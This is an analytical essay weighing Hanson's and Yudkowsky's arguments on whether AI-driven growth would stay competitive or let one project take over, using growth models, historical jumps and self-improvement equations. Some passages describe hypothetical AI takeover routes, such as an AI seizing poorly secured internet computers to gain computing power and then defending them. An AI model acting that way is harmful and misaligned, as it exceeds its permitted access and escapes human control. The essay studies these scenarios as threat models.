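Hanson chose some of his scenario's assumptions because they seemed most likely and others because they were simple to analyse. He calls the result a baseline from which others can work out variations.

| Assumption | Hanson's treatment |
|---|---|
| Markets are competitive | Baseline |
| Governments regulate little and do not limit copying | Baseline, with an argument that worldwide control is very difficult |
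| Owners can enforce property, including rights over their own minds | Partly argued, from better surveillance, identity tags and secure software |
| No actor gets far ahead | Argued, from the complexity of minds and the many small steps in innovation |

Hanson only briefly discusses variations on his main scenario, such as stronger global governance, merging minds and weaker computer security. Two of these variations are among the main routes to a singleton. His main scenario therefore describes what a competitive em economy would be like, but gives less reason to think it would stay competitive.

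Hanson makes his strongest case for the last assumption, but it depends partly on the order in which the technologies arrive. Ems need cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells. If cheap computers come last, everyone can see ems coming and many groups can prepare, so he expects a broad transition. If scans come last, people will still anticipate the change, but fewer will take part. If cell models come last, the transition will be narrow and unexpected. He therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models. Researchers are still far from either scanning a human brain or modelling all its cells, so the present state of the science does not suggest a broad transition.

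Parts of Hanson's economy are also concentrated. About a thousand clans collect most wages, and clans act as units in finance, politics, labour negotiations and legal liability. If a thousand clans had equal shares, their Herfindahl index would be only 0.001, but Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. Most ems live in a few large city-states, and five of equal size would give an index of 0.20. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than today, because a leader could run faster than everyone else and fill positions of trust with spurs of itself. He expects fewer small wars but more big ones. In Hirshleifer's terms, the main rivals are a few cities and coalitions.

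### If AI comes before ems

Hanson's growth model applies to AI as well as to ems, but the rest of his scenario depends on ems finding work. If an em costs $2 an hour to run and an AI system does the same work for $0.50, the wage falls to $0.50 and nobody runs ems for that job. If this is true of every job, the age of em never begins.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson answers that the objection usually assumes one team will invent an AI that can do everything. He considers such a large single innovation far out of line with experience. If AI instead improves job by job, plenty of tasks should remain for ems whenever they arrive. He thinks his scenario would still be relevant if working ems earned only 10 per cent of world income.

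That reply is weaker than it looks, because AI could take every job without any single team being responsible, if many competing firms each automated a few. And if ems did earn 10 per cent of income, the owners of AI systems and other capital would receive most of the rest. Whether power stayed divided would then depend mainly on how many such owners there were, and much less on clans.

His views on the timing of AI have changed less than the technology has. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by the research group AI Impacts, records his earlier opinion that the AI boom looked like previous booms and gave no good reason to expect human-level AI within about five years. In 2024 he still thought it quite possible that people would do some jobs better than machines in 2100. He follows the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. This measures the economy directly,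 but it may lag well behind what AI systems can do because firms take time to reorganize around a new technology.

Hanson now gives AI in general the leading role. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he writes that the next great acceleration will most likely come from an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations or "in more alien forms". He expects this transition within the next few centuries and thinks it would take about a decade. He has not given up the original scenario, however, and in 2026 he presented *The Age of Em* again at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a charity that promotes advanced technology.

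## Whether past jumps in growth count against a takeover by one project

Hanson does not expect any one project to get far ahead of the rest in the next acceleration, partly because of what happened in earlier ones. The world economy has sped up sharply a few times before, and he argues that the pioneers gained a smaller advantage each time. His argument builds on a statistical model he had developed ten years earlier, which covers growth over the past two million years.

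### Two million years of growth in three curves

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in May 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. The economic historian Brad De Long had derived most of these from population figures, because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so output rose and fell with population. For the distant past, Hanson substituted newer estimates of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC, the only two points in the series older than 10,000 BC.

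Each growth mode in the model is an exponential curve. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, Hanson used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. The larger a is, the closer C comes to whichever mode is bigger, and the more abruptly the economy switches from one to the other. C's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is close to zero, the switch is very slow because these weights stay nearly equal even when x and y are far apart.

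Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Farming's weight then rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings of the farming mode. For the change from farming to industry, a is 0.094, and the same rise takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 doublings of the industrial mode. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

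| Mode | Doubling time | Date it becomes the larger part | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson took the row for animal brains from fossils of the largest animals and added it as the mode that came before people, so it does not describe an economy. No one has observed the world economy doubling every 6.3 years, either. In 2000 it was doubling about every 15 years, and in the model this slower growth is due to a transition to industry that is only half complete.

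If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as one of the last three, dividing 6.3 years by that factor gives a new doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But a plain sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 and the same number of free parameters. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the same method then gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Two curves that fit past data almost equally well can therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

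Hanson preferred the three-mode curve, though it did worse in his own test. When he fitted both curves to data from before 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the three-mode curve predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. With Hanson's numbers, the three-mode curve rises about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, puts the actual growth at twofold.

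### How the forecast changed

Hanson has stated the forecast in several ways. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, he wrote that within about 50 years the economy might begin doubling every one month to four years. In May 2000 he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. He substantially revised the paper that autumn, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version he claimed only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days rather than years.

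In 2008 Hanson restated the forecast for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He used the observed doubling time of 15 years for industry, gave past jumps in growth as 60-fold to 250-fold, and predicted a new doubling time of a week to a month. These figures are inconsistent, because 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks and 15 years divided by 60 is three months. A week to a month is roughly right only if one starts from six years, the doubling time that industry is still slowly approaching according to Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004).

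His dates are even less certain. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the three-mode curve puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and both dates have passed without one. If it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did, the jump comes in about 2072. In all these versions, growth speeds up at least several-fold, but we cannot tell from the data whether the economy would then double in weeks or in years.

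### The argument from shrinking advantages

These curves don't show who would own the growth, since world product could double every two weeks whether it belonged to one owner or to billions. Hanson took up the question of ownership in two blog posts in June 2008. *History of Transition Inequality* compared how much the pioneers gained at each past jump, and *Outside View of Singularity*, posted a day later, used that comparison to forecast the next one.

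Taking the outside view means forecasting from the statistics of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that this often works better. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline too. Hanson thinks people who imagine an AI taking over the world make the same mistake, because they reason from a detailed story in which errors quickly add up.

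His argument has four premises:

1. History contains a few comparable jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry.
2. The pioneers gained less of an advantage over everyone else at each jump.
3. The causes of this decline are still at work.
4. The next jump will be of the same kind.

He concludes that the next jump should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

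There is evidence that pioneers gained less from later jumps in growth than from earlier ones. The first multicellular organisms were probably a tiny lineage, and in Hanson's account their descendants came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, though a reader objected that they dominate only the small part of life that people find interesting. Everyone alive now descends from a few thousand early humans who lived through population bottlenecks, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained less, since many of their neighbours learned to farm in time to survive. Hanson estimates that the pioneers of industry gained even less.

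One of the three causes Hanson suggests is that *each doubling time contains fewer generations*. If a human generation is 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy 36, and the industrial economy less than one. Suppose pioneers keep their lead for a tenth of a doubling time, and their families grow 1 per cent faster than others in each generation. Their relative numbers would then multiply by almost 8,000 among hunters, but rise by only about 4 per cent among farmers.

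Another cause is *better sharing of information*. Neighbours can copy a useful farming method and survive, whereas a useful gene can spread only if its carriers have more descendants than others, so the rest die out.

The last is *wider interdependence*. Groups that depend on each other cannot easily displace each other. Hanson writes that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He expects that as more of the world becomes connected, a small group will find it harder to leave the rest behind.

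### Separate jumps or one long acceleration

The argument needs separate jumps, and Roodman's work casts some doubt on them. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he assumes that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, each doubling of the economy takes the same time. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of the economy then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Because intervals that shrink in this way add up to a finite time, the model reaches infinite output at a definite date, with a median estimate of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable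 and might either explode or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output.

On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from one rising line. But the line does not fit every period well. Roodman tested it by fitting the model to the data before a given date and simulating what would come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above what the model predicted. He concludes that the nineteenth century probably did break with the past, as in Hanson's model. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts.

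Roodman also points out an oddity in Hanson's curves, which treat the growth that led to farming and industry as already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, though too small to notice. If ever-faster growth modes kept following each other, Hanson's model would also reach infinity in a finite time.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the evidence, doubts that the data can support either model. For most of history, the figures for world product are population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. The earliest figure in Roodman's series is 4 million people times $400 a year. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.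 When he fitted a formula like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent could have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value at which growth doesn't accelerate, but he thinks the data are too poor for this to prove much.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that some acceleration must have happened between the first farms and the first factories. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes. Hanson can explain this because in his model farming was only a small part of the economy until about 4900 BC. Garfinkel thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so deeply in their energy sources, institutions and ways of learning that separate eras remain plausible.

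Some archaeological evidence supports Hanson's model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he says it implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites excavations that date stone-tipped spears to 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they do not favour Hanson over Roodman, because one long acceleration would also look gradual.

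If Roodman's single line is right, there are no separate groups of pioneers to compare, so Hanson's argument has no past cases to rest on. But that would do little to support Yudkowsky's view. In the theory behind Roodman's model, growth accelerates across the whole economy because an idea can spread from one person to everyone without being used up. A single project could produce a similar acceleration on its own only if it kept its ideas to itself and didn't need anyone else's.

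### Who gained from farming

Hanson estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali descended from invading farmers, and the rest from local people. He wrote this before geneticists could read ancient genomes in large numbers. DNA from skeletons has since shown a more one-sided result in much of Europe. The first farmers of central Europe and Britain descended mostly from migrants whose ancestors had farmed in Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, and only slightly from local foragers. Forager ancestry recovered somewhat in later centuries as the two populations mixed.

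Around 3000 BC, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began moving into Europe and replaced much of the farmers' ancestry. As a result, the DNA of living Europeans makes the first farmers look less successful than they were. A moderate share of farmer ancestry today can mean that most foragers learned to farm, or that farmers displaced most of them and later migrants diluted the farmers' share. The second is closer to the truth in northern and central Europe.

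Other regions had a different history. Around the Baltic, foragers remained for thousands of years after farming reached central Europe. In Anatolia itself, the early farmers descended largely from local foragers, so farming spread there mainly because foragers learned it.

Hanson's figure is therefore too low for parts of Europe, and farming brought a larger advantage there than he thought. The declining trend he described may still hold, since earlier replacements were even more complete. For example, people outside Africa today get only about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, which is less than most early European farmers got from local foragers.

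But a group can displace others without any single power controlling the world. The farmers who spread across Europe displaced the foragers while living in thousands of separate villages with no common ruler. Even if an AI-based economy displaced humans as thoroughly, it could still consist of many competing powers.

### Who gained from industry

Hanson again counts descendants to estimate the gains from industry. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's population in 1500, and he doubts that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Western Europeans. He concludes that the Western Europeans gained by a factor of less than 2.5, although 50 per cent divided by 18 per cent is closer to 2.8.

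The size of the starting group limits how large this factor can be. A group with 18 per cent of the population can increase its share at most 5.6-fold, even if it replaces everyone else, whereas a group with a millionth could increase its share a million-fold. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from treating all of Western Europe as the pioneer of industry, while the pioneers of earlier jumps were small bands or single lineages. Hanson also gives the farmers' share of the population only after they had spread, so his figures do not show whether the factor was larger for farming than for industry.

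A reader of Hanson's post objected that what matters is power, not the number of descendants. The two differed greatly in the colonial empires. Around 1920, Britain had 2 to 3 per cent of the world's people, but its empire ruled about a quarter of them. Counting descendants would capture little of British rule in India, where few Britons settled. Hanson acknowledges that Western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants, but he does not work out how much more or discuss conquest.

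Europeans made some of these conquests before they industrialized. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, with much help from European diseases, and the East India Company controlled large parts of India before steam power had transformed the British economy. Hanson starts his count in 1500, so he includes these earlier gains and may overstate how much industry increased the number of Western Europeans. But industry made later conquests much easier, especially in Africa, where Europeans arrived with steamboats and machine guns.

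But Britain never came close to ruling its main rivals. Germany and the United States adopted industrial methods within decades, and both produced more steel than Britain by 1914. Most of the colonies had become independent by the 1970s. This history supports Hanson's view that one country could not keep such a technology to itself. It also shows that inequality between those with the technology and those without it could be extreme and last for several generations.

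### Whether the three causes would still work

The fall in the number of generations per doubling time would probably reverse. A typical em would experience 83 years during each monthly doubling, which is nearly three generations of 30 years, compared with half a generation per doubling today. If a generation is instead the time it takes to make a copy, and copying takes an hour, about 700 generations would fit in a month. The supply of hardware would limit the total number of copies, but a successful clan could still outbid others for existing hardware. Hanson concedes that this cause is sensitive to changes in generation times, and he relies more on the other two, which he calls "relatively robust trends".

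He also assumes that others find similar innovations within a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If they need a fixed number of months instead, a lead becomes more valuable as growth speeds up.

Information might spread more or less easily than before. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that people can usually work out how a farm or factory operates, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, where outsiders would find it extremely hard to reverse-engineer. But a rival who buys or steals a copy of the files gets the whole mind at once, whereas a factory owner needed years to train workers in a new method. Which effect is stronger depends on computer security and on what companies choose to publish or sell.

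Interdependence is the most persuasive of Hanson's three causes, at least at the start. A project that buys chips, electricity and equipment from others has to share its gains with them, and they can refuse to supply it. This protection disappears if the project's machines can do every job, from mining ore to making chips. The reader who wrote about secret code also argued that earlier technologies left people with other work to do, but AI could take most of the economy out of human control.

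Hanson's example of Western Europe is less reassuring about weaker societies. Interdependence helped France and Germany, which traded with Britain as near equals, but it did much less for people whom Europeans could conquer. In a world with several AI powers, the powers might likewise be roughly equal while everyone else has very little influence.

### Which past cases should count

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with two other past changes: the start of life, when the first molecule that could copy itself appeared, and the arrival of human brains, which could design things that evolution could not. Both introduced a new way of finding better designs, and he thinks AI would too. Farming and industry came from human brains that worked much as they had before. He concludes that anyone who expects such a change to leave things roughly as they were will look "pathetically overconservative".

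He does not claim that this settles the matter. He calls such arguments "reference class tennis", since each side can answer the other's examples with its own. People will say afterwards that the change was like the origin of life if one AI project races ahead, or like the invention of farming if the whole economy accelerates together. One commenter on the blog LessWrong classed the whole subject with beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that such beliefs had always been wrong.

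Yudkowsky's cases extend Hanson's trend when arranged by date, so they contradict it less directly than they seem to. If all life descends from the first self-copying molecule, that molecule took over completely. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely, farmers partly displaced foragers, and industrial nations displaced fewer people still. Hanson expects AI to continue this trend. Yudkowsky would group AI with the first two cases because it introduces a new kind of designer, as they did. It is hard to tell from history who is right, because those two cases are also the oldest.

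The sample is too small to separate the two explanations. If the advantages at four jumps were unrelated to their dates, they would still fall in strictly decreasing order one time in 24, or one time in six with only three jumps. Hanson also chose the cases and measures after looking at history, which makes a chance pattern easier to find. He argues that critics should add relevant cases to the data instead of throwing his out. That is good advice with many cases, but here adding one or two can change the answer.

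Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that a trend can fail when its cause changes. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, and if minds that think a million times faster took over their work, he would expect progress to speed up, even if the trend had held for a century. He therefore prefers to reason from causes, and accepts that this gives him only vague predictions without dates or growth rates.

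In 1960, for example, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity in November 2026. As Roodman recounts, population growth instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve failed because greater wealth had led to more people for most of history, but in the twentieth century families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

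Causal reasoning can also go wrong, and people use the outside view partly to guard against that. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on foreign affairs generally predicted political events less accurately than simple statistical models did. But researchers could check those experts because they made many similar forecasts, and nobody has such a record for changes as rare as the arrival of farming.

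In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson warned readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Yudkowsky complained that this made any further argument look like an excuse. Hanson answered that he had gone on to debate the details at length, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He judges an argument by how well tested its concepts are, and he thinks those of economics have a better record than Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds.

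Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson said one or two bits, meaning he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. A break in the series need not mean a takeover, because growth might also speed up by less than before, or not at all. But it would leave his forecast of moderate inequality without its historical support, and the case against a takeover would then depend on how AI projects improve their systems and how quickly others can copy them.

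## Whether one project could improve itself ahead of all others

An economy can grow very fast without anyone pulling ahead. If a thousand equal AI firms all double in size every month, each is about 4,000 times larger after a year but still has a thousandth of the total. If only one firm doubles every month and the others double every year, that firm outgrows the other 999 combined in about 11 months. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether one project would outgrow everyone else in a local takeoff, or foom.

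*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the two men's blog posts from 2008 and a transcript of their live debate in 2011. Early on, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent. A few weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not require an AI to gain this power in one week, and that two years would do. Other people might well notice a rise that took two years, so Hanson's estimate might not cover it. Someone could therefore accept that estimate and still think it likely that one project will end up far ahead.

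### Yudkowsky's case for self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argued that this would differ from earlier progress. Natural selection produced the human brain, and human brains produced science and technology, but science has so far done very little to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program would get better at finding improvements with each one it made, which Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement.

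He compares it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends 10 dollars of interest every year has collected 30 dollars after three years. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns a little more each year, because the growth now depends on how much there already is. For an AI, a simple equation of this kind is

dA/dt = c × A^q

In the equation dA/dt = cA^q, A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, c is a constant, and q measures how much ability helps to produce more ability. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − q) times as long as the one before. If q is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If q is 1, the doubling time never changes. If q is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so if the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. Growth explodes in this way whenever q is above 1, until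 the AI reaches some physical limit. Roodman's formula for the world economy has the same form, and his estimate corresponds to q = 1.55.

Yudkowsky does not think that any such equation can describe a real self-improving AI, because he expects sudden jumps and bottlenecks. But he concludes from equations of this type that self-improvement should either run out quickly or explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He gives examples of self-improvement running out. A compiler, a program that turns other programs into machine code, can make itself perhaps 50 per cent faster by processing its own code, but it gains nothing by doing this again. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, and those rules found a few more improvements before progress stopped.

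Hanson objected that in a real economy dozens of factors change together, and growth in some speeds up growth in others through several loops, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Modeling only two of these factors and ignoring the rest, including diminishing returns, can easily produce an equation that goes to infinity. This is a good reply to the claim that steady growth would need a coincidence, but it is weaker as a forecast, because an economy's loops have always included human brains that nobody could upgrade.

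Even explosive growth need not be confined to one project. Suppose engineers run as software on the computers they design, and need 18 months of their own time to double a computer's speed. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second takes 9, the third takes 4.5, and the whole series takes no more than three years. Yudkowsky used a toy model of this type for a whole civilization of uploads, and meant it to hold only while chips could still get faster. The model doesn't favour any one firm, and if all firms can buy the same chips, their engineers speed up together.

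### The chain reaction

A later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons. The number k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron then meets more uranium before it escapes.

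Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Fermi knew this and stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. Someone who didn't know it and kept adding bricks would have had little warning before growth sped up.

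The same arithmetic applies to improvements to an AI. If each one leads to k more of the same size, 100 improvements made by human programmers grow to 200 in total when k is 0.5 and to 1,000 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, and the comparison is no evidence of what k is for AI, but it shows why delays matter. An AI that can rewrite its software in an afternoon benefits immediately, while one that needs faster chips must wait for someone to build a factory.

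He calls the quantity in question the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by using its present ability to improve itself. He describes three possible cases:

- *Fizzle (k below 1).* Each gain costs far more effort than the last. If improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work might bring 3 units of improvement, and putting those 3 back to work would raise the total to only 3.001. A million artificial geniuses would then achieve little more than one.
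- *Combustion (k just above 1).* AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up across the whole economy. No one AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- *Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).* The first AI to reach this point improves its software, buys or steals more computing power, and soon designs technology that nobody else has.

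His main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, so he infers that better brain designs did not become much harder to find. He also sees no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above human level, since human thinking has obvious flaws and neurons are millions of times slower than transistors.

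An AI might also find a lot of unused hardware. Yudkowsky imagines one that would need fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or rents computers, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it think only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement takes effect on all the new machines.

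Hanson answered that a flaw can be easy to see but hard to correct. He can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Christiano raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large jump in that ability. Companies, however, try to make AI useful at every stage, so they are likely to have found the easy gains already. He therefore expects that before a vastly superhuman AI arrives, a slightly worse one will transform the economy. He defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. That would still be very fast growth, but many firms would have AI systems nearly as good as the best one.

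### UberTool and the engineer who came close

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve each other. It plans to spend millions improving them in secret, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. In his view, only about three sets of mutually improving tools in history had noticeably changed the growth of the world economy.

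The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and shared work on a screen. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who improve them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

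Hanson doubts that a visit to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need more than a few important ideas. They also need thousands of small insights, which build up slowly in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse might save an engineer some time but would not improve the engineer's brain, which does most of the engineering. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence against an ordinary company taking over the world with better software, but weaker evidence about a company whose software can replace its engineers.

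### A few large insights or many small ones

Hanson wrote near the end of the 2008 debate that the disagreement was probably about how much an AI depends on its architecture, the basic design, and how much on its content, the many details it has learned or been given. Content is easier to share and accumulates slowly. If architecture matters most, a small group with a brilliant idea might get far ahead of everyone else. He calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it about a million times as effective. He thought this was still far too little for a takeover, and he had seen no sign of such a series of insights in AI research.

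For the same total progress, one team is more likely to gain a large lead if progress comes from a few big insights than from many small ones. Suppose ten equal teams work in secret, and each new insight is equally likely to go to any of them. If there are ten insights and each doubles a system's ability, an average team finds one and doubles its ability, but there is a 60 per cent chance that some team finds at least three and improves at least eightfold. Now suppose the same total progress comes from about 700 insights worth 1 per cent each. An average team finds 70 and again doubles its ability, but because luck averages out over so many insights, the luckiest team finds only about 80 and improves 2.2-fold.

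Hanson also thought that the takeover Yudkowsky described would require an implausible amount of growth. He estimated that an AI would have to become more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable, which is about 66 doublings. To do this in a week, it would have to double its ability every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky answered that he instead expected programmers to spend some years bringing an AI to the critical point. From there, an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, or 7 to 20 doublings, might be enough for the AI to develop molecular nanotechnology. This claim is less extreme, but other projects could use those years to catch up.

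### What makes the winner's lead large or small

To compare AI with other industries, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. He asked readers to think of firms each designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone.

| Effect on the winner's lead | Factors |
|---|---|
| Larger | Unequal resources; past wins that help a firm win again; resources that are cheap to seize and defend; more time or money spent before the contest ends; quality that depends on a few crucial choices; legal barriers to sharing; demand that is very sensitive to quality; users who prefer whatever others use |
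| Smaller | Firms that need inputs from each other; leaks of information; shared standards; antitrust action; separate niches in which each firm can survive |
| Could go either way | The number of competitors; deals to share the winnings |

As the number of competitors grows, the gap between the best and the second best shrinks, but the gap between the best and the average widens. Firms that own shares in each other may not mind if one of them gets far ahead, but they have less reason to keep secrets from each other.

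Yudkowsky accepted the list and added more factors. One was recursivity, or how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a better version of itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Another was whether a gain for one competitor is a loss for the others. Many firms can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over the internet's unguarded computers first can then defend them against other AIs. Hanson did not see why AI systems should benefit more from their past wins than human teams with good tools do.

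AI today has features from both of the first two rows of the table. Developers use similar chips and designs, and people take what they know from one company to another. But the largest developers have far more computing power than most others and spend much more on each new model than they used to, which, according to the same list, should make leads larger.

### Why the gains might stay in one project

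Yudkowsky also expected large leads because improvements to one AI would be hard to transfer to another. In 2008 every research group built its AI in its own way, and nobody could buy what one system had learned and plug it into another. Even two copies of the same program, he argued, would store the idea of an apple in different forms if they learned it separately. Transferring a design change between programs with different designs would be harder still. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement, so its gains would not spread to other projects.

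Hanson replied that most new technologies start in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on one. Early alternatives included steam-powered cars and post sent through pneumatic tubes. Researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would have a reason to. Once most developers followed common standards, they could share content, and the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

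Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson could be right about this and humans could still be unsafe. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that they will not jointly race ahead of humans. Two AIs with similar designs might be able to exchange improvements, but nobody could install them in a biological brain.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead in months does not say how far ahead a project is unless one also knows how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles at a constant interval, the leader is ahead by a factor of

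2^(lead / doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | Advantage with a lead of four months | Lead that gives an advantage of only 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| Four months | 2 times | 40 days |
| Month | 16 times | 10 days |
| Fortnight | about 400 times | under 5 days |

Hanson's argument from past growth modes assumes that rivals catch up within a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If a project leads by four months when ability doubles every year, its lead shrinks to ten days when ability doubles every month, and it is never more than 26 per cent ahead. If rivals always need four months to catch up, the same project is 16 times ahead once ability doubles monthly. People who agree about how fast ability will grow can therefore still disagree about whether one project could get far ahead.

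With a constant doubling time, a fixed lead in months gives a fixed advantage, so the leader stays 16 times ahead. In an explosion, the advantage grows. Suppose q = 2 in the equation above, as in the civilization that runs on its own computers. Ability is then inversely proportional to the time left until the equation reaches infinity. With a year left, a project with a four-month lead is 1.3 times as capable as its rival. With one month left, it is five times as capable, and with one day left, more than 100 times. No real system follows the equation to the end, but a project that hits its limits late enough could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive advantage.

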